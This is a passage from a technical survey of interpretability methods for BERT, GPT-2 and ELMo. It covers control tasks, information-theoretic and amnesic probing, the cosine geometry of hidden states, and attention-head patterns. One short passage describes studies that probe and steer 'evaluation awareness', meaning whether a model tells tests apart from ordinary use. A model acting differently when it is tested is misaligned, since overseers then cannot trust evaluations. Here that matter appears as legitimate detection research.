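The two corrections to accuracy rank ELMo's layers differently for parts of speech. Selectivity is higher at layer 2, but code length is shorter at layer 1. Selectivity rises when word identity becomes harder to read, whereas the code length for the real tags measures only how hard those tags are to learn. So asking which layer represents parts of speech better makes little sense without first choosing which measure defines "better".

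### The argument for the strongest probe

Control tasks favour probes that are bad at memorising, and description length penalises complex probes. But *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) argues that to find out how much information the hidden states contain, researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex.

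They define that information as the mutual information between the tag T and the hidden state R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag beforehand, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains after making perfect use of the hidden state. No real probe is perfect, so its average loss per tag is at least H(T | R). Subtracting that loss from H(T) gives a lower bound on the information the hidden state carries about the tag. For English, H(T) was 3.61 bits and the best probe on multilingual BERT had a loss of 0.23 bits, so the hidden states carry at least 3.38 bits. A weaker probe would have had a higher loss and given a looser bound. On this view, there is no difference between a probe that has learned the task and hidden states that encode the answer.

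The same framework also implies that BERT's hidden states can't contain more information about grammar than the sentence does, because BERT computes them from the sentence. If every sentence produces different vectors, which is almost certain, one could in principle recover the sentence from its vectors, so the hidden states contain exactly as much information as the text. A perfect probe would therefore measure how well a sentence determines its tags, which is a fact about English, not BERT.

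This makes the claim that BERT's hidden states contain syntactic information nearly empty, though it doesn't make probing pointless. The interesting question is how easy the information is to extract. Pimentel and colleagues reach the same conclusion and recommend that future work define ease of extraction properly, though they do not attempt it themselves. Voita and Titov's code length is a reasonable candidate for that definition.

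Their experiments measured how much information BERT adds to fastText, a set of static word vectors. For parts of speech, multilingual BERT gave higher estimates than fastText in only five of eleven languages, and the largest gain was 8.8% of the total uncertainty, in Korean. For types of dependency links, it gave higher estimates in all eleven, but the largest gain was only 12.2%, in English. Some part-of-speech gains were negative, as low as −4.2% in Turkish. The true gain can't be negative, because a hidden state that identifies the word contains everything a static vector does. So these estimates still depend on the training data and the probe.

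Pimentel and colleagues criticised control tasks for not being much like language. A word like "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but a control task gives it the same tag everywhere, so the ideal solution is a lookup table. They also saw no reason to penalise memorisation, since people learn words partly by memorising them.

Hewitt and Liang noticed that their larger probe often labelled the "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, and suspected that it was combining cues in ways that did not reflect ELMo. Pimentel and colleagues instead see such mistakes as a reason to train a better probe. The disagreement may matter less in practice than it seems to. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) found that randomising the labels and randomising the vectors are equivalent as controls.

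### Control accuracy depends on the model too

Control tasks assume that a model's vectors cannot encode random tags, so any success at predicting those tags must come from the probe. If so, the probe should predict them equally well from any vectors. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this in *Probing via Prompting* by comparing GPT-2 with a copy whose weights were all random. They used two ordinary probes and their own method, which adds a trained prefix to the input and has GPT-2 itself produce the tag.

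| Method | Real tags, trained GPT-2 | Real tags, untrained GPT-2 | Random tags, trained GPT-2 | Random tags, untrained GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 38.8 | 48.8 | 35.8 |
| Probe with hidden layers | 94.0 | 47.9 | 69.6 | 45.7 |
| Prompting | 94.3 | 13.1 | 74.5 | 7.7 |

All three methods learned random tags much better from the trained model. GPT-2 can't have encoded the tags themselves, so its trained vectors probably helped by making words easier to tell apart. Control accuracy therefore depends on both the probe and the vectors. Hewitt and Liang's layer comparison already relied on this, since the same linear probe had a control accuracy of 71.2 on one layer of ELMo and 65.2 on the next.

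The two checks give opposite results for the prompting method. Its selectivity on the trained model is 19.8, the lowest of the three, which suggests that it learns the most on its own. But on the untrained model it hardly improves on always choosing the most common tag, which suggests that it learns the least. The conclusion of a study that reports only one check could therefore depend on which one it reports.

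### Properties that the task does not need

The methods so far concern how much information a probe can extract, not whether the model uses it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether models use such information in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* by training them on a task in which a property could not help.

The task was natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. To make tense useless for this task, Ravichander and colleagues built what they call a control dataset, keeping only the pairs whose main verbs were both in the past tense. They trained one set of models on these 69,652 pairs and another on an equally large sample of the full data, then probed both sets for tense on separate sentences.

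With one recurrent encoder, the probe identified tense with 82.8% accuracy when tense was useless and 82.9% when it was useful, compared with 50% for guessing. The results for subject and object number were similar. Memorising words does not explain this, because the words that carried the property in the probe's training sentences did not appear in its test sentences.

Most of the information came from the pretrained word vectors that the encoder started with. When the word vectors were random at the start, accuracy on tense fell to about 63%, but it was still the same whether or not tense was useful. In another experiment, the encoder had to judge whether two artificial strings began with the same letter. The researchers inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. A probe could detect the "c" well above chance, even though it was irrelevant to the task.

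None of these models was a transformer. The design is hard to apply to BERT's pre-training because nearly any grammatical property could help to predict a missing word. Training on a corpus with only past-tense verbs would also produce a rather different model. But the results are still a good reason to doubt that a model relies on a property just because a probe can find it. They also suggest that a failed probe can be more informative than a successful one.

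### Amnesic probing

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether BERT uses a property, such as part of speech, by removing it from the hidden states and measuring how well BERT still predicts words.

A linear classifier trained to predict the tag from BERT-base's final hidden states has weights that pick out certain directions in the 768-dimensional space. The part of every hidden state that lies along those directions can then be removed. For example, if a two-number hidden state is (2, 1) and the classifier's weights are (0.6, 0.8), the classifier's score is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Subtracting the score times the weights, 2 × (0.6, 0.8), leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has a score of 0. Every other hidden state also has a score of 0 after the same operation.

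A new classifier can usually still find the property along other directions, so the experimenter trains one on what is left and removes its directions too. The experimenter repeats this until a classifier does no more than one point better than always choosing the most common tag. BERT's output layer then predicts words from the reduced hidden states.

Removing any directions does some damage, so Elazar and colleagues removed an equal number of random directions for comparison. They also gave the correct label back to the model and retrained its output layer to test whether losing that one property explained the damage. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly, a high figure because the words were visible in the input.

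| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction, property removed | Word prediction, random directions removed | Word prediction, label given back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of dependency link | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
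| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

The clearest evidence that the model uses information a probe can find is for the 12 broad parts of speech. Removing them lowered the model's accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by 4 or 5. A probe also finds phrase boundaries with about 84% accuracy, but removing them did not lower the model's accuracy.

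Elazar and colleagues also count dependency links among the properties that matter for word prediction, but the evidence is weak. Erasing the information about these links meant removing 738 of the hidden state's 768 dimensions, and removing dimensions at random did almost as much damage. They also found no correlation between probe accuracy and a property's importance for word prediction, but a test on only six properties could hardly have detected one.

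They repeated the experiment with each word masked, as in BERT's pre-training. Accuracy fell from 57% to 33% when they removed information about the 12 parts of speech, but only to 55% when they removed information at random. Accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82% to 17%, while accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. In several cases BERT replaced a function word with a content word, such as "and" with "rotate". For dependency links, the targeted and random removals both left accuracy at 4.7%, so the masked experiment gives no evidence about them.

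When the words are visible, a probe can find the 12 parts of speech at every layer with over 80% accuracy, but removing that information hurt word prediction most at layer 11. When the words are masked, removing it did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12. Removing phrase boundaries had some effect in the middle layers with masked words, so BERT may use them there and no longer need them at the end. The layer where a probe finds a property most easily is therefore a poor guide to where BERT depends on it. This particularly affects the pipeline idea, which places the part-of-speech stage early.

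Amnesic probing removes only what a linear classifier can find, and later layers sometimes recovered a property that had been removed from an earlier one. It can also remove other features correlated with the property. The results are strongest where removing random directions did little damage and giving the label back to the model restored the lost performance, as with the 12 parts of speech.

Some evidence also favours probes. In an experiment Belinkov describes, researchers used a probe for subject–verb agreement to adjust a recurrent language model's internal vectors. The model then handled difficult agreement sentences better, so that probe had found information the model used.

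### Probes on recent language models

Researchers still use simple probes, but often for properties that have little to do with grammar, such as evaluation awareness (whether a model distinguishes a test from ordinary use). *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) built 480 linear probes, one for each of six datasets at each of a model's 80 layers. Each probe is a direction, the difference between the average vector for test prompts and the average for ordinary prompts. The paper compared these probes with random directions and with simple rules based on prompt length or special tokens. These baselines help check whether the prompts differ in some trivial way, but they are not control tasks in Hewitt and Liang's sense.

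*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) built similar directions for six models from only 16 pairs of prompts. It scored them on new prompts, then added them to the models' internal vectors to see whether behaviour changed. This second test gives evidence about whether a direction affects the model, which accuracy alone cannot show. Accuracy also depended a good deal on which token the probe read. For one of the six models, it was near chance in most layers when the probe read the last token of the prompt.

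Control tasks need some redesign when probes are used to predict the effects of patching. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written-out reasoning help it reach the answer when patched into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position. A control task that gives each word a random label would not detect this. The paper instead shuffled the real labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on the result. The real probes did better than the control probes in all 50 cases, with an average selectivity of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Selectivity here is the real probe's AUROC minus the control probe's, where AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random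 failure.

*Cosine Misleads* (2026) gave each question in a test for vision-language models a random answer letter. Selectivity was above 25 points at the position where the model produces its answer, but below 10 at a position that was supposed to carry intermediate reasoning. The check was useful because it weakened the evidence from the probe at the second position.

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) observes that work on refusal and evaluation awareness had not applied control tasks to the kind of probe direction the paper examines, and that these tasks must be adapted for it. The paper randomises both the labels and the directions. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that deleting a single direction does not test whether a model needs the information. Amnesic probing tries to avoid this problem by training a new classifier after every removal.

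## Geometry and similarity of the hidden states

A probe can detect only the properties that an experimenter has labeled. Researchers can also measure how close hidden states are to one another without choosing a property first, for example to see how much the vector for "dog" changes from one sentence to the next.

### Cosine similarity across contexts

The usual measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) uses it to study BERT-base, GPT-2 and ELMo on sentences in which the same words recur in different contexts.

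A word's self-similarity in a given layer is the average cosine similarity between its vectors over all pairs of its occurrences. For example, the self-similarity of "dog" would be 1 if the layer gave it the same vector at every occurrence. Intra-sentence similarity is the average cosine similarity between each word vector in a sentence and the mean of those vectors.

Both numbers are hard to interpret if all the vectors in a layer point in similar directions, a condition called anisotropy. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted from each a baseline equal to the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen words in the same layer.

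Suppose, with invented numbers, that "dog" has the vectors (2, 1) and (1, 2) in two sentences and "tax" has the vector (−1, 1). Now append the number 5 to all three:

| Pair | Cosine with two numbers | Cosine with the 5 appended |
|---|---|---|
| dog, dog | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| first dog, tax | −0.32 | 0.84 |
| second dog, tax | 0.32 | 0.91 |

Appending the 5 raises the self-similarity of "dog" from 0.80 to 0.97, but it also raises the baseline, the average cosine between "dog" and "tax", from 0 to 0.88. Subtracting the baseline gives an adjusted self-similarity of 0.09, down from 0.80, so the 0.97 is not good evidence that context hardly matters.

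Vectors for random words were surprisingly similar in the real models. In GPT-2, their average cosine similarity was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and close to 1 in layer 12. BERT's vectors also became more alike with depth, but their similarity peaked at layer 11. After the adjustment, self-similarity fell in the higher layers of all three models and was almost zero in GPT-2's last layer. Ethayarajh concluded that upper layers produce more context-specific vectors.

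Words such as "the" and "of" had some of the lowest self-similarities, although they have few distinct meanings. This is good evidence that the models do not give each word one fixed vector per dictionary sense.

Intra-sentence similarity is the average cosine similarity between a sentence's word vectors and their mean. Ethayarajh found that words in the same sentence became less similar in BERT's upper layers but remained more similar than random words, typically by more than 0.20. In GPT-2, they were no more similar than random words. The BERT result is weaker than it looks because each word's vector contributes to the mean it is compared with. Ten vectors of equal length, all at right angles to one another, would have an intra-sentence similarity of 1/√10, or about 0.32, against a baseline of 0.

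Ethayarajh also reported that, after adjustment, a single static vector could explain less than 5% of the variance in a word's hidden states. This figure probably refers to variation around the word's average vector, since vectors with a high average cosine share a direction that accounts for much of their length. If so, it doesn't show how well the average could substitute for the hidden states. Static vectors that Ethayarajh extracted from BERT's first layer did better than GloVe on most word benchmarks. On SimLex-999, which compares cosines with human ratings of word similarity, they scored 0.315, compared with 0.194 for GloVe and 0.233 for vectors from layer 12.

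### A few extreme dimensions

In the example with "dog" and "tax", one number out of three made all the vectors look alike. Something similar happens in BERT and GPT-2, as Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, showed by splitting the cosine into a contribution from each dimension:

contribution of dimension i = u_i v_i / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

These contributions add up to the cosine. For the two occurrences of "dog", the cosine is 0.97, and the appended 5 contributes 25/30, or 0.83, to it.

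Timkey and van Schijndel averaged the contributions over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. They then removed the dimensions with the largest contributions and measured how much of the variation in the original cosines the new cosines explained. The table shows selected layers, with one dimension removed for BERT and three for GPT-2. Each hidden state has 768 dimensions.

| Layer | BERT: average cosine | Share from top dimension | Variation explained without it | GPT-2: average cosine | Share from top three | Variation explained without them |
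|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 16% | 100% | 0.48 | 16% | 100% |
| 1 | 0.15 | 54% | 89% | 0.63 | 64% | 89% |
| 3 | 0.23 | 79% | 51% | 0.59 | 70% | 85% |
| 6 | 0.38 | 79% | 34% | 0.49 | 74% | 68% |
| 9 | 0.38 | 74% | 22% | 0.47 | 71% | 49% |
| 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 5% | 0.64 | 81% | 35% |
| 12 | 0.37 | 69% | 21% | 0.89 | 97% | 23% |

In layer 11 of BERT, a single dimension accounts for 88% of the average cosine. Removing it almost completely changes which pairs of tokens look similar. (The paper prints the same values for removing three and five dimensions in every transformer layer, so one of those columns may be a copying error.)

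These "rogue dimensions" respond strongly to full stops and to the first position in the input. To test whether they matter for prediction, Timkey and van Schijndel set each dimension to zero and measured how much the model's word probabilities changed. In GPT-2's final layer, removing the dimensions that dominated cosine similarity had a negligible effect. The mismatch between influence on similarity and influence on prediction was milder in BERT, so BERT's extreme dimensions may still affect its predictions.

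Subtracting a baseline corrects for a high average cosine, but the extreme dimensions can still determine which pairs are more similar than others. After removing five dimensions, Timkey and van Schijndel found that random words had an average cosine of at most 0.25 in every layer of every model. Occurrences of the same word were clearly more similar than random words in all layers, including GPT-2's last, so much of the apparent loss of word identity in the upper layers came from how similarity was measured. With those dimensions removed, intra-sentence similarity rose with depth.

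Their preferred correction is standardization, which subtracts each dimension's mean over a corpus and divides by its standard deviation. Subtracting the mean would be enough in the toy example, where the extra number is always 5, but it was not enough in GPT-2's last layer because the extreme dimensions there also vary a lot.

Standardization brought cosines closer to human ratings of word similarity in nearly all layers, except the early layers of BERT. After standardization, the last layers matched the ratings about as well as the middle ones. The test used 4,577 word pairs and averaged each word's hidden states over at least 200 sentences, so it concerns general word meaning rather than meaning in a particular sentence. The result does not contradict Liu and colleagues' finding that middle layers were the most useful to linear probes, because a linear probe learns a separate weight for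 each dimension and can give a small weight to dimensions with extreme values.

Bonino, Ghione and Cirrincione (2025), in *The Geometry of BERT*, proposed another measure of alignment, the cone index. It is the length of the sum of all the output vectors in a layer:

cone index = ‖x_1 + x_2 + … + x_n‖

The index is larger when the vectors point in similar directions, because they cancel less in this sum. For n vectors of length r with an average cosine of c, the index equals r√(n + n(n − 1)c). A hundred vectors of length 1 would give an index of 10 if they were all at right angles to one another and about 71 if their average cosine were 0.5.

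Bonino and colleagues found that the index rose with depth, and interpreted this as the model increasingly selecting particular directions. But the plot shows a single input, and the model was a BERT-base fine-tuned to identify SARS-CoV-2 variants from RNA. They also did not test whether a few dimensions caused the rise. The result is compatible with the growing anisotropy in language models but adds little evidence about them.

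### Parse trees and word senses

Hewitt and Manning's structural probe recovers parse trees from squared distances between transformed hidden states. In *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (2019), Coenen, Reif and colleagues proved that unsquared distances could not do the same.

Even a simple tree in which one word has three dependents cannot be embedded in Euclidean space with its distances preserved. Each dependent should be 1 away from the main word and 2 away from the other dependents, so the main word must lie exactly halfway between any two of them. The second and third dependents must then both be at the point opposite the first, which makes the distance between them 0 instead of 2.

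Squared distances avoid this problem when each link has a direction perpendicular to all the others, which takes n − 1 dimensions for a sentence of n words. Random directions also work approximately, because they are nearly perpendicular when there are many dimensions. A model could therefore build such a layout link by link, without first working out the whole tree, but Coenen and colleagues did not show that BERT does this.

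Coenen and colleagues compared this ideal with the transformed hidden states from layer 16 of BERT-large. Every link should have a squared length of 1, but the averages ranged from about 1.2 to 2.5 depending on the type of link. Particles, such as "up" in "give up", were at the low end, and links within fixed multiword expressions were at the high end. They suggested that BERT represents something about grammar beyond the tree. The differences could also come partly from the structural probe, which only approximates the tree.

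To study word senses, Coenen and colleagues plotted the hidden states of a word from 1,000 Wikipedia sentences. The hidden states for "die" formed separate clusters for three of its meanings, and within one cluster their position varied with the number of people who died. Such plots flatten 768 dimensions to two and can be misleading, so they also ran a numerical test. They averaged BERT-base's hidden states for each sense in a labelled corpus, then gave each new occurrence the sense with the nearest average. This scored an F1 of 71.1, compared with 64.8 for always choosing the most frequent sense and 70.1 for the same method with ELMo. The score rose steadily from layer to layer.

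Coenen and colleagues suspected that word-sense information occupies a smaller part of the space, separate from syntax. A learned transformation to 128 dimensions kept the accuracy at 71.2%, but a random transformation to 128 dimensions still reached 69.6%, so high accuracy in few dimensions is weak evidence for a special subspace. They also argued for a separate subspace because the transformations for word sense and syntax appeared to use nearly perpendicular directions.

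Coenen and colleagues tested the effect of context by taking 25,096 pairs of sentences that use the same word in different senses, such as "went to London" and "went prone on his stomach", and joining each pair with "and". The share of final hidden states that were closer to the average for the wrong sense rose from 2.43% in the separate sentences to 8.23% in the joined ones. Adding a random sentence had no such effect, so the extra length does not explain the errors. Information from the other sentence evidently reached the word's vector, but the experiment does not show how.

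### Recovering a token from its hidden state

A hidden state that absorbs so much from its surroundings may no longer represent the token at its own position. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, using 408 passages averaging 58 tokens. For each layer of BERT-base, they trained a matrix to turn a token's hidden state back into its input embedding. They then found the input embedding in the same passage that was closest to the result and counted how often it belonged to the right token.

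The success rate fell gradually with depth but was still 93% at layer 12, compared with 1.7% for guessing. Without the trained matrix, hidden states stayed close to their input embeddings up to about layer 4, and the rate then declined steadily. A matrix trained on layer 1 recovered fewer than 70% of the tokens in layers 11 and 12. The later layers therefore kept most of the identifying information, but in a different form.

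The input embeddings include the token's position, which could have made the search easier. Brunner and colleagues cite evidence that BERT discards much of its positional information after layer 3, so position is unlikely to explain the whole result. Still, picking the right token from about 58 candidates requires much less information than reconstructing its entire input embedding.

The second measurement was an estimate of how much each input token contributes to a hidden state. It used gradients, which give the effect on the hidden state of a very small change in an input embedding, and divided the size of each token's effect by the total over all tokens.

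| Layer | Median contribution of the token itself | Tokens for which another token contributes more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

Even in layer 1, more than two thirds of the measured influence typically comes from other tokens. But the token itself contributes much more than an average neighbour. At layer 12, its share is about six times the 1.7% that each token would get from an even split among 58 tokens.

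Nearby tokens contributed the most at every depth, although nothing in the attention formula favours them, and distant tokens contributed more in the upper layers. [CLS] was an exception, drawing mainly on the tokens around the [SEP] between the two segments. This makes sense for a model trained to predict whether one segment follows the other.

These percentages measure sensitivity to small changes, so 10.7% does not mean that a tenth of the vector "is" the original word. But they show how much mixing has occurred in the vectors that upper-layer heads attend to, even though most of those vectors can still be used to identify their own tokens.

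### Why a hidden state does not identify a head

Similarities between hidden states sometimes match attention patterns. In *Opening the Black Box*, Ballout, Krumnack and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned BERT on nested arithmetic, such as finding the maximum of a list that contains the minimum of another list. In two examples, the tokens that determined the answer had similar hidden states in layer 12, and the attention maps of other examples also highlighted such tokens. But the researchers measured similarity with raw dot products, which also increase with vector length. Even a more careful comparison would not have shown which heads produced the similarity.

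The reason lies in how a layer combines its parts. Brunner and colleagues write the output of multi-head attention as a sum over heads. Ignoring constant terms, the vector for token i after the attention step, before normalisation, is

h_i + Σ_k Σ_j a_k(i, j) u_k(j)

where h_i is the hidden state from the previous layer, a_k(i, j) is the attention weight from token i to token j in head k, and u_k(j) is what token j contributes through that head. The contribution u_k(j) is the value vector after multiplication by the head's part of the output matrix. The feed-forward network then adds another vector, which it computes from the result.

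In this example, the input has two tokens, "dogs bark", and there are two heads. In both heads, "dogs" contributes (2, 0) and "bark" contributes (0, 2). In the first pair of maps below, each token attends mostly to itself in one head and mostly to the other token in the second head. In the second pair, both heads spread their attention evenly.

| Maps | Weights from "dogs" to dogs, bark | Weights from "bark" to dogs, bark | Output for "dogs" | Output for "bark" |
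|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised, head 1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | (1.8, 0.2) | (0.2, 1.8) |
| Specialised, head 2 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.1 | (0.2, 1.8) | (1.8, 0.2) |
| Specialised, sum | | | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Even, head 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Even, head 2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Even, sum | | | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |

The sums are identical, so with the same incoming hidden states, everything computed afterwards is identical too. A probe on the layer's output or any measure of distance would give the same results in both cases, even though the specialised maps have clear patterns that the even ones lack.

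The two heads in the example make the same contributions, which would be unusual in a trained model, but the ambiguity does not depend on that. For one token in a 128-token input, each head has 128 attention weights that must sum to 1, so 127 of them can vary freely. The 12 heads of a BERT-base layer therefore have 12 × 127 = 1,524 free weights, while their summed output has only 768 numbers. With the contributions held fixed, many combinations of weights give the same output. Brunner and colleagues proved a related result for single heads.

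Anyone with the whole model can compute a layer's attention maps from its input and its query and key matrices, but the layer's output alone does not determine them. A property found in the output of layer 7 may have arrived unchanged through the residual connection or come from the feed-forward network, so finding it there does not show that the layer's attention was involved.

In the experiment with the joined sentences, one head may have attended directly from one "went" to the other, or several heads may have passed the information through the words in between. Either could have caused the shift in the hidden state, and telling them apart requires the attention maps and experiments that disable particular heads.

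## Attention patterns found by inspection

Researchers compiled the first lists of attention patterns by noting which shapes recurred in attention maps. In a square map like the toy example for "[CLS] dogs bark [SEP]", each row shows where one token attends. A head that always attends to the same token produces a vertical stripe, and one that attends to the previous token produces a diagonal line just left of the main diagonal.

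### Vig's six patterns

Vig (2019), in *Deconstructing BERT*, described six attention patterns in BERT-base. He adapted a visualisation tool built for translation models. The tool shows the tokens in two columns and draws a line from each token to those it attends to, with thicker lines for larger attention weights. He tried several inputs but illustrated the patterns with one pair of sentences, "I went to the store." and "At the store, I bought fresh strawberries."

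| Pattern | Vig's example | Shape in a square map |
|---|---|---|
| Next word | "i" attends almost entirely to "went" | Diagonal just right of the main one |
| Previous word | "went" attends mostly to "i" | Diagonal just left of the main one |
| Identical or related words | The first "store" attends to itself and the second "store" | Main diagonal plus scattered cells |
| Identical or related words in the other sentence | The second "store" attends mostly to the first | Scattered cells far from the diagonal |
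| Words that help to predict the word | "straw" and "##berries" attend to each other | Scattered cells, none on the main diagonal |
| Special tokens | "store" attends mostly to the two [SEP] tokens | Vertical stripes |

The next-word pattern was the clearest, but [SEP] attended mostly to [CLS] rather than to the next token. The head that linked "straw" and "##berries" also gave a lot of weight to [CLS], so it could almost have been classed with the special-token heads. The matches for "store" are between identical words, so they do not show whether those heads respond to a word's form or its meaning. Vig compared such visualisations to Rorschach tests and called his interpretations preliminary.

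Vig (2019), in *Deconstructing BERT, Part 2*, wrote that BERT can act like a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order. A head that spreads its attention evenly over a sentence behaves similarly.

Vig (2019), in *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models*, extended the tool to GPT-2 and added two views. The model view shows a thumbnail of every head for one input, which makes recurring shapes easy to spot. Horizontal lines mean that tokens attend to themselves, and a triangle of converging lines means that they all attend to the first token. In a square attention map, these patterns would appear as the main diagonal and a vertical stripe.

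Many GPT-2 heads put all their attention on the first token. Vig suggested that a head does this when the input lacks whatever it normally responds to. Other GPT-2 heads linked the items in a list or picked out prepositions or acronyms. In BERT, he found one head that attended within each sentence and another that attended from one sentence to the other.

The neuron view shows the individual entries of the query and key vectors, which can help explain how a head produces its pattern. In one GPT-2 head, attention decreased gradually with distance. The queries of all tokens except the first were nearly the same, so the pattern hardly depended on which word was attending. At a few of the 64 entries, the product of query and key fell as the distance grew, and these entries appeared to cause most of the decrease in attention.

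### Measurements on BERT-base

Vig did not count how many heads followed each pattern. Clark and colleagues measured attention in all 144 heads of BERT-base on 1,000 random Wikipedia segments. Each segment contained two consecutive paragraphs and had at most 128 tokens, including two [SEP] tokens.

Most heads gave little weight to the current token. Four heads, in layers 2, 4, 7 and 8, gave more than half of their attention to the previous token on average. Five others, two in layer 2 and one each in layers 1, 3 and 6, gave more than half to the next token. By this threshold, the patterns that are easiest to see in an attention map describe only 9 of the 144 heads, or about 6%.

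Attention to special tokens was far more common. In layers 6 to 10, over half of all attention went to [SEP]. If every token spread its attention evenly over 128 tokens, the two [SEP] tokens would together get about 1.6%. Heads in early layers attended more to [CLS], and heads in the deepest layers attended more to full stops and commas.

Each [SEP] token directed more than 90% of its attention to itself and the other [SEP]. It therefore probably does not gather information from the whole segment for other tokens to read, and Clark and colleagues suspected that attending to [SEP] is a no-op for a head. The uncased version of BERT showed similar attention to special tokens, so the pattern is probably not an accident of one training run.

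Clark and colleagues also measured how widely each head spreads its attention, using entropy. For one token's attention weights a_1, a_2 and so on, the entropy is

H = −Σ_j a_j ln a_j

Entropy is measured in nats when calculated with the natural logarithm. Suppose a token in a four-token input has attention weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. The large weight contributes 0.97 × 0.030, or about 0.03, and each small one contributes 0.01 × 4.6, or about 0.05. The entropy is about 0.17 nats. If all four weights are 0.25 instead, each contributes about 0.35 and the entropy is about 1.39 nats.

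Raising e to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of tokens a head attends to, which is 1.2 in the narrow example and 4 in the broad one. The highest possible entropy for 128 tokens is ln 128, or 4.85 nats.

Some heads had very high entropy, especially in the first layer. They typically gave no single word more than 10% of their attention, so their output was close to an average over the whole segment. Attention from [CLS] was also broad in the last layer, with an entropy of 3.89 nats, equivalent to an even spread over about 49 tokens. That makes sense because next-sentence prediction uses the final hidden state of [CLS].

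Entropy does not show which tokens receive the attention. A head that always attends to the previous token and one that always attends to a single [SEP] both have entropy close to zero, so entropy is useful only alongside the other measures.

### The first token in GPT-2

*Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (Vig and Belinkov, 2019) reports similar measurements for GPT-2 small, which also has 144 heads, using 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. On average, 57% of attention went to the first token, and in some heads the share was more than 97%.

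Part of this comes from the one-sided context, which leaves early tokens with few others to attend to. If every token spread its attention evenly over the available tokens, the first token of a 28-token sentence, about the average length in this sample, would receive 14% of the total. The measured share is about four times that. Vig and Belinkov called this pattern null attention and excluded it from their other measurements, because tokens seemed to attend to the first position by default when nothing elsewhere was relevant.

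They also tested whether a head's attention depends on position or on content. Their measure, variability, compares the weight a_ij(x) between positions i and j in sentence x with the average ā_ij for the same two positions over all sentences:

variability = Σ |a_ij(x) − ā_ij| / (2 Σ a_ij(x))

Both sums run over all sentences and pairs of positions. A head with the same map for every sentence has a variability of 0. A simple example has two sentences and only one attending token, the fourth. In one sentence it gives all its weight to the second token, and in the other to the third. Each of these two tokens receives an average weight of 0.5, and each of the four weights differs from its average by 0.5. The differences and the weights each add up to 2, so the variability is 2/(2 × 2), or 0.5.

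A head that attended to the previous token had a variability of only 0.004. Variability can therefore separate positional heads from others without anyone recognising the pattern by eye, although Vig and Belinkov computed it only on the first ten tokens of each sentence. Positional heads were concentrated in the early layers.

### Five classes of map

Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, estimated how often each pattern occurs after fine-tuning. They used BERT-base on seven tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests, and sorted the maps into five classes:

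- Vertical: stripes, mainly from attention to [CLS] and [SEP].
- Diagonal: attention to the previous or next token.
- Vertical plus diagonal: a mixture of these two shapes.
- Block: attention within each sentence, which gives two bright squares when the input has two sentences.
- Heterogeneous: maps that vary with the input and have no distinct structure.

They labelled about 400 maps by hand, and 30% of these were vertical. They then trained a convolutional neural network, a kind of image classifier, to assign the classes, and ran it on up to 1,000 validation examples per task. With 144 heads, that is up to 144,000 maps per task.

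The classifier reached an F1 score of 0.86 "on the annotated dataset". Kovaleva and colleagues do not mention a held-out set, so the score may come from maps the classifier had trained on. A network with eight convolutional layers could memorise much about 400 images, so its accuracy on new maps may have been lower. They also do not report how often two people would give a map the same label.

The heterogeneous class contained every map that did not fit the other four classes. Its share ranged from 32% on MRPC (paraphrase recognition) to 61% on QQP (duplicate-question recognition). Kovaleva and colleagues expected linguistically informative attention to be in this class. Some of its maps may follow grammatical or semantic relations, but others may have no useful interpretation, so the 61% is only an upper bound on the share of linguistically informative heads.

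The upper bound is a proportion of the maps the classifier labelled. The same head can produce a diagonal map for one input and a heterogeneous one for another, so 61% of maps need not mean 61% of heads. The bound also covers only information beyond adjacency and special tokens. Grammatical partners are often neighbours, and when Kovaleva and colleagues searched for heads that link verbs to their subjects, the candidates had diagonal maps. A head with diagonal maps might therefore follow grammar some of the time, but this would not be visible from the map alone.

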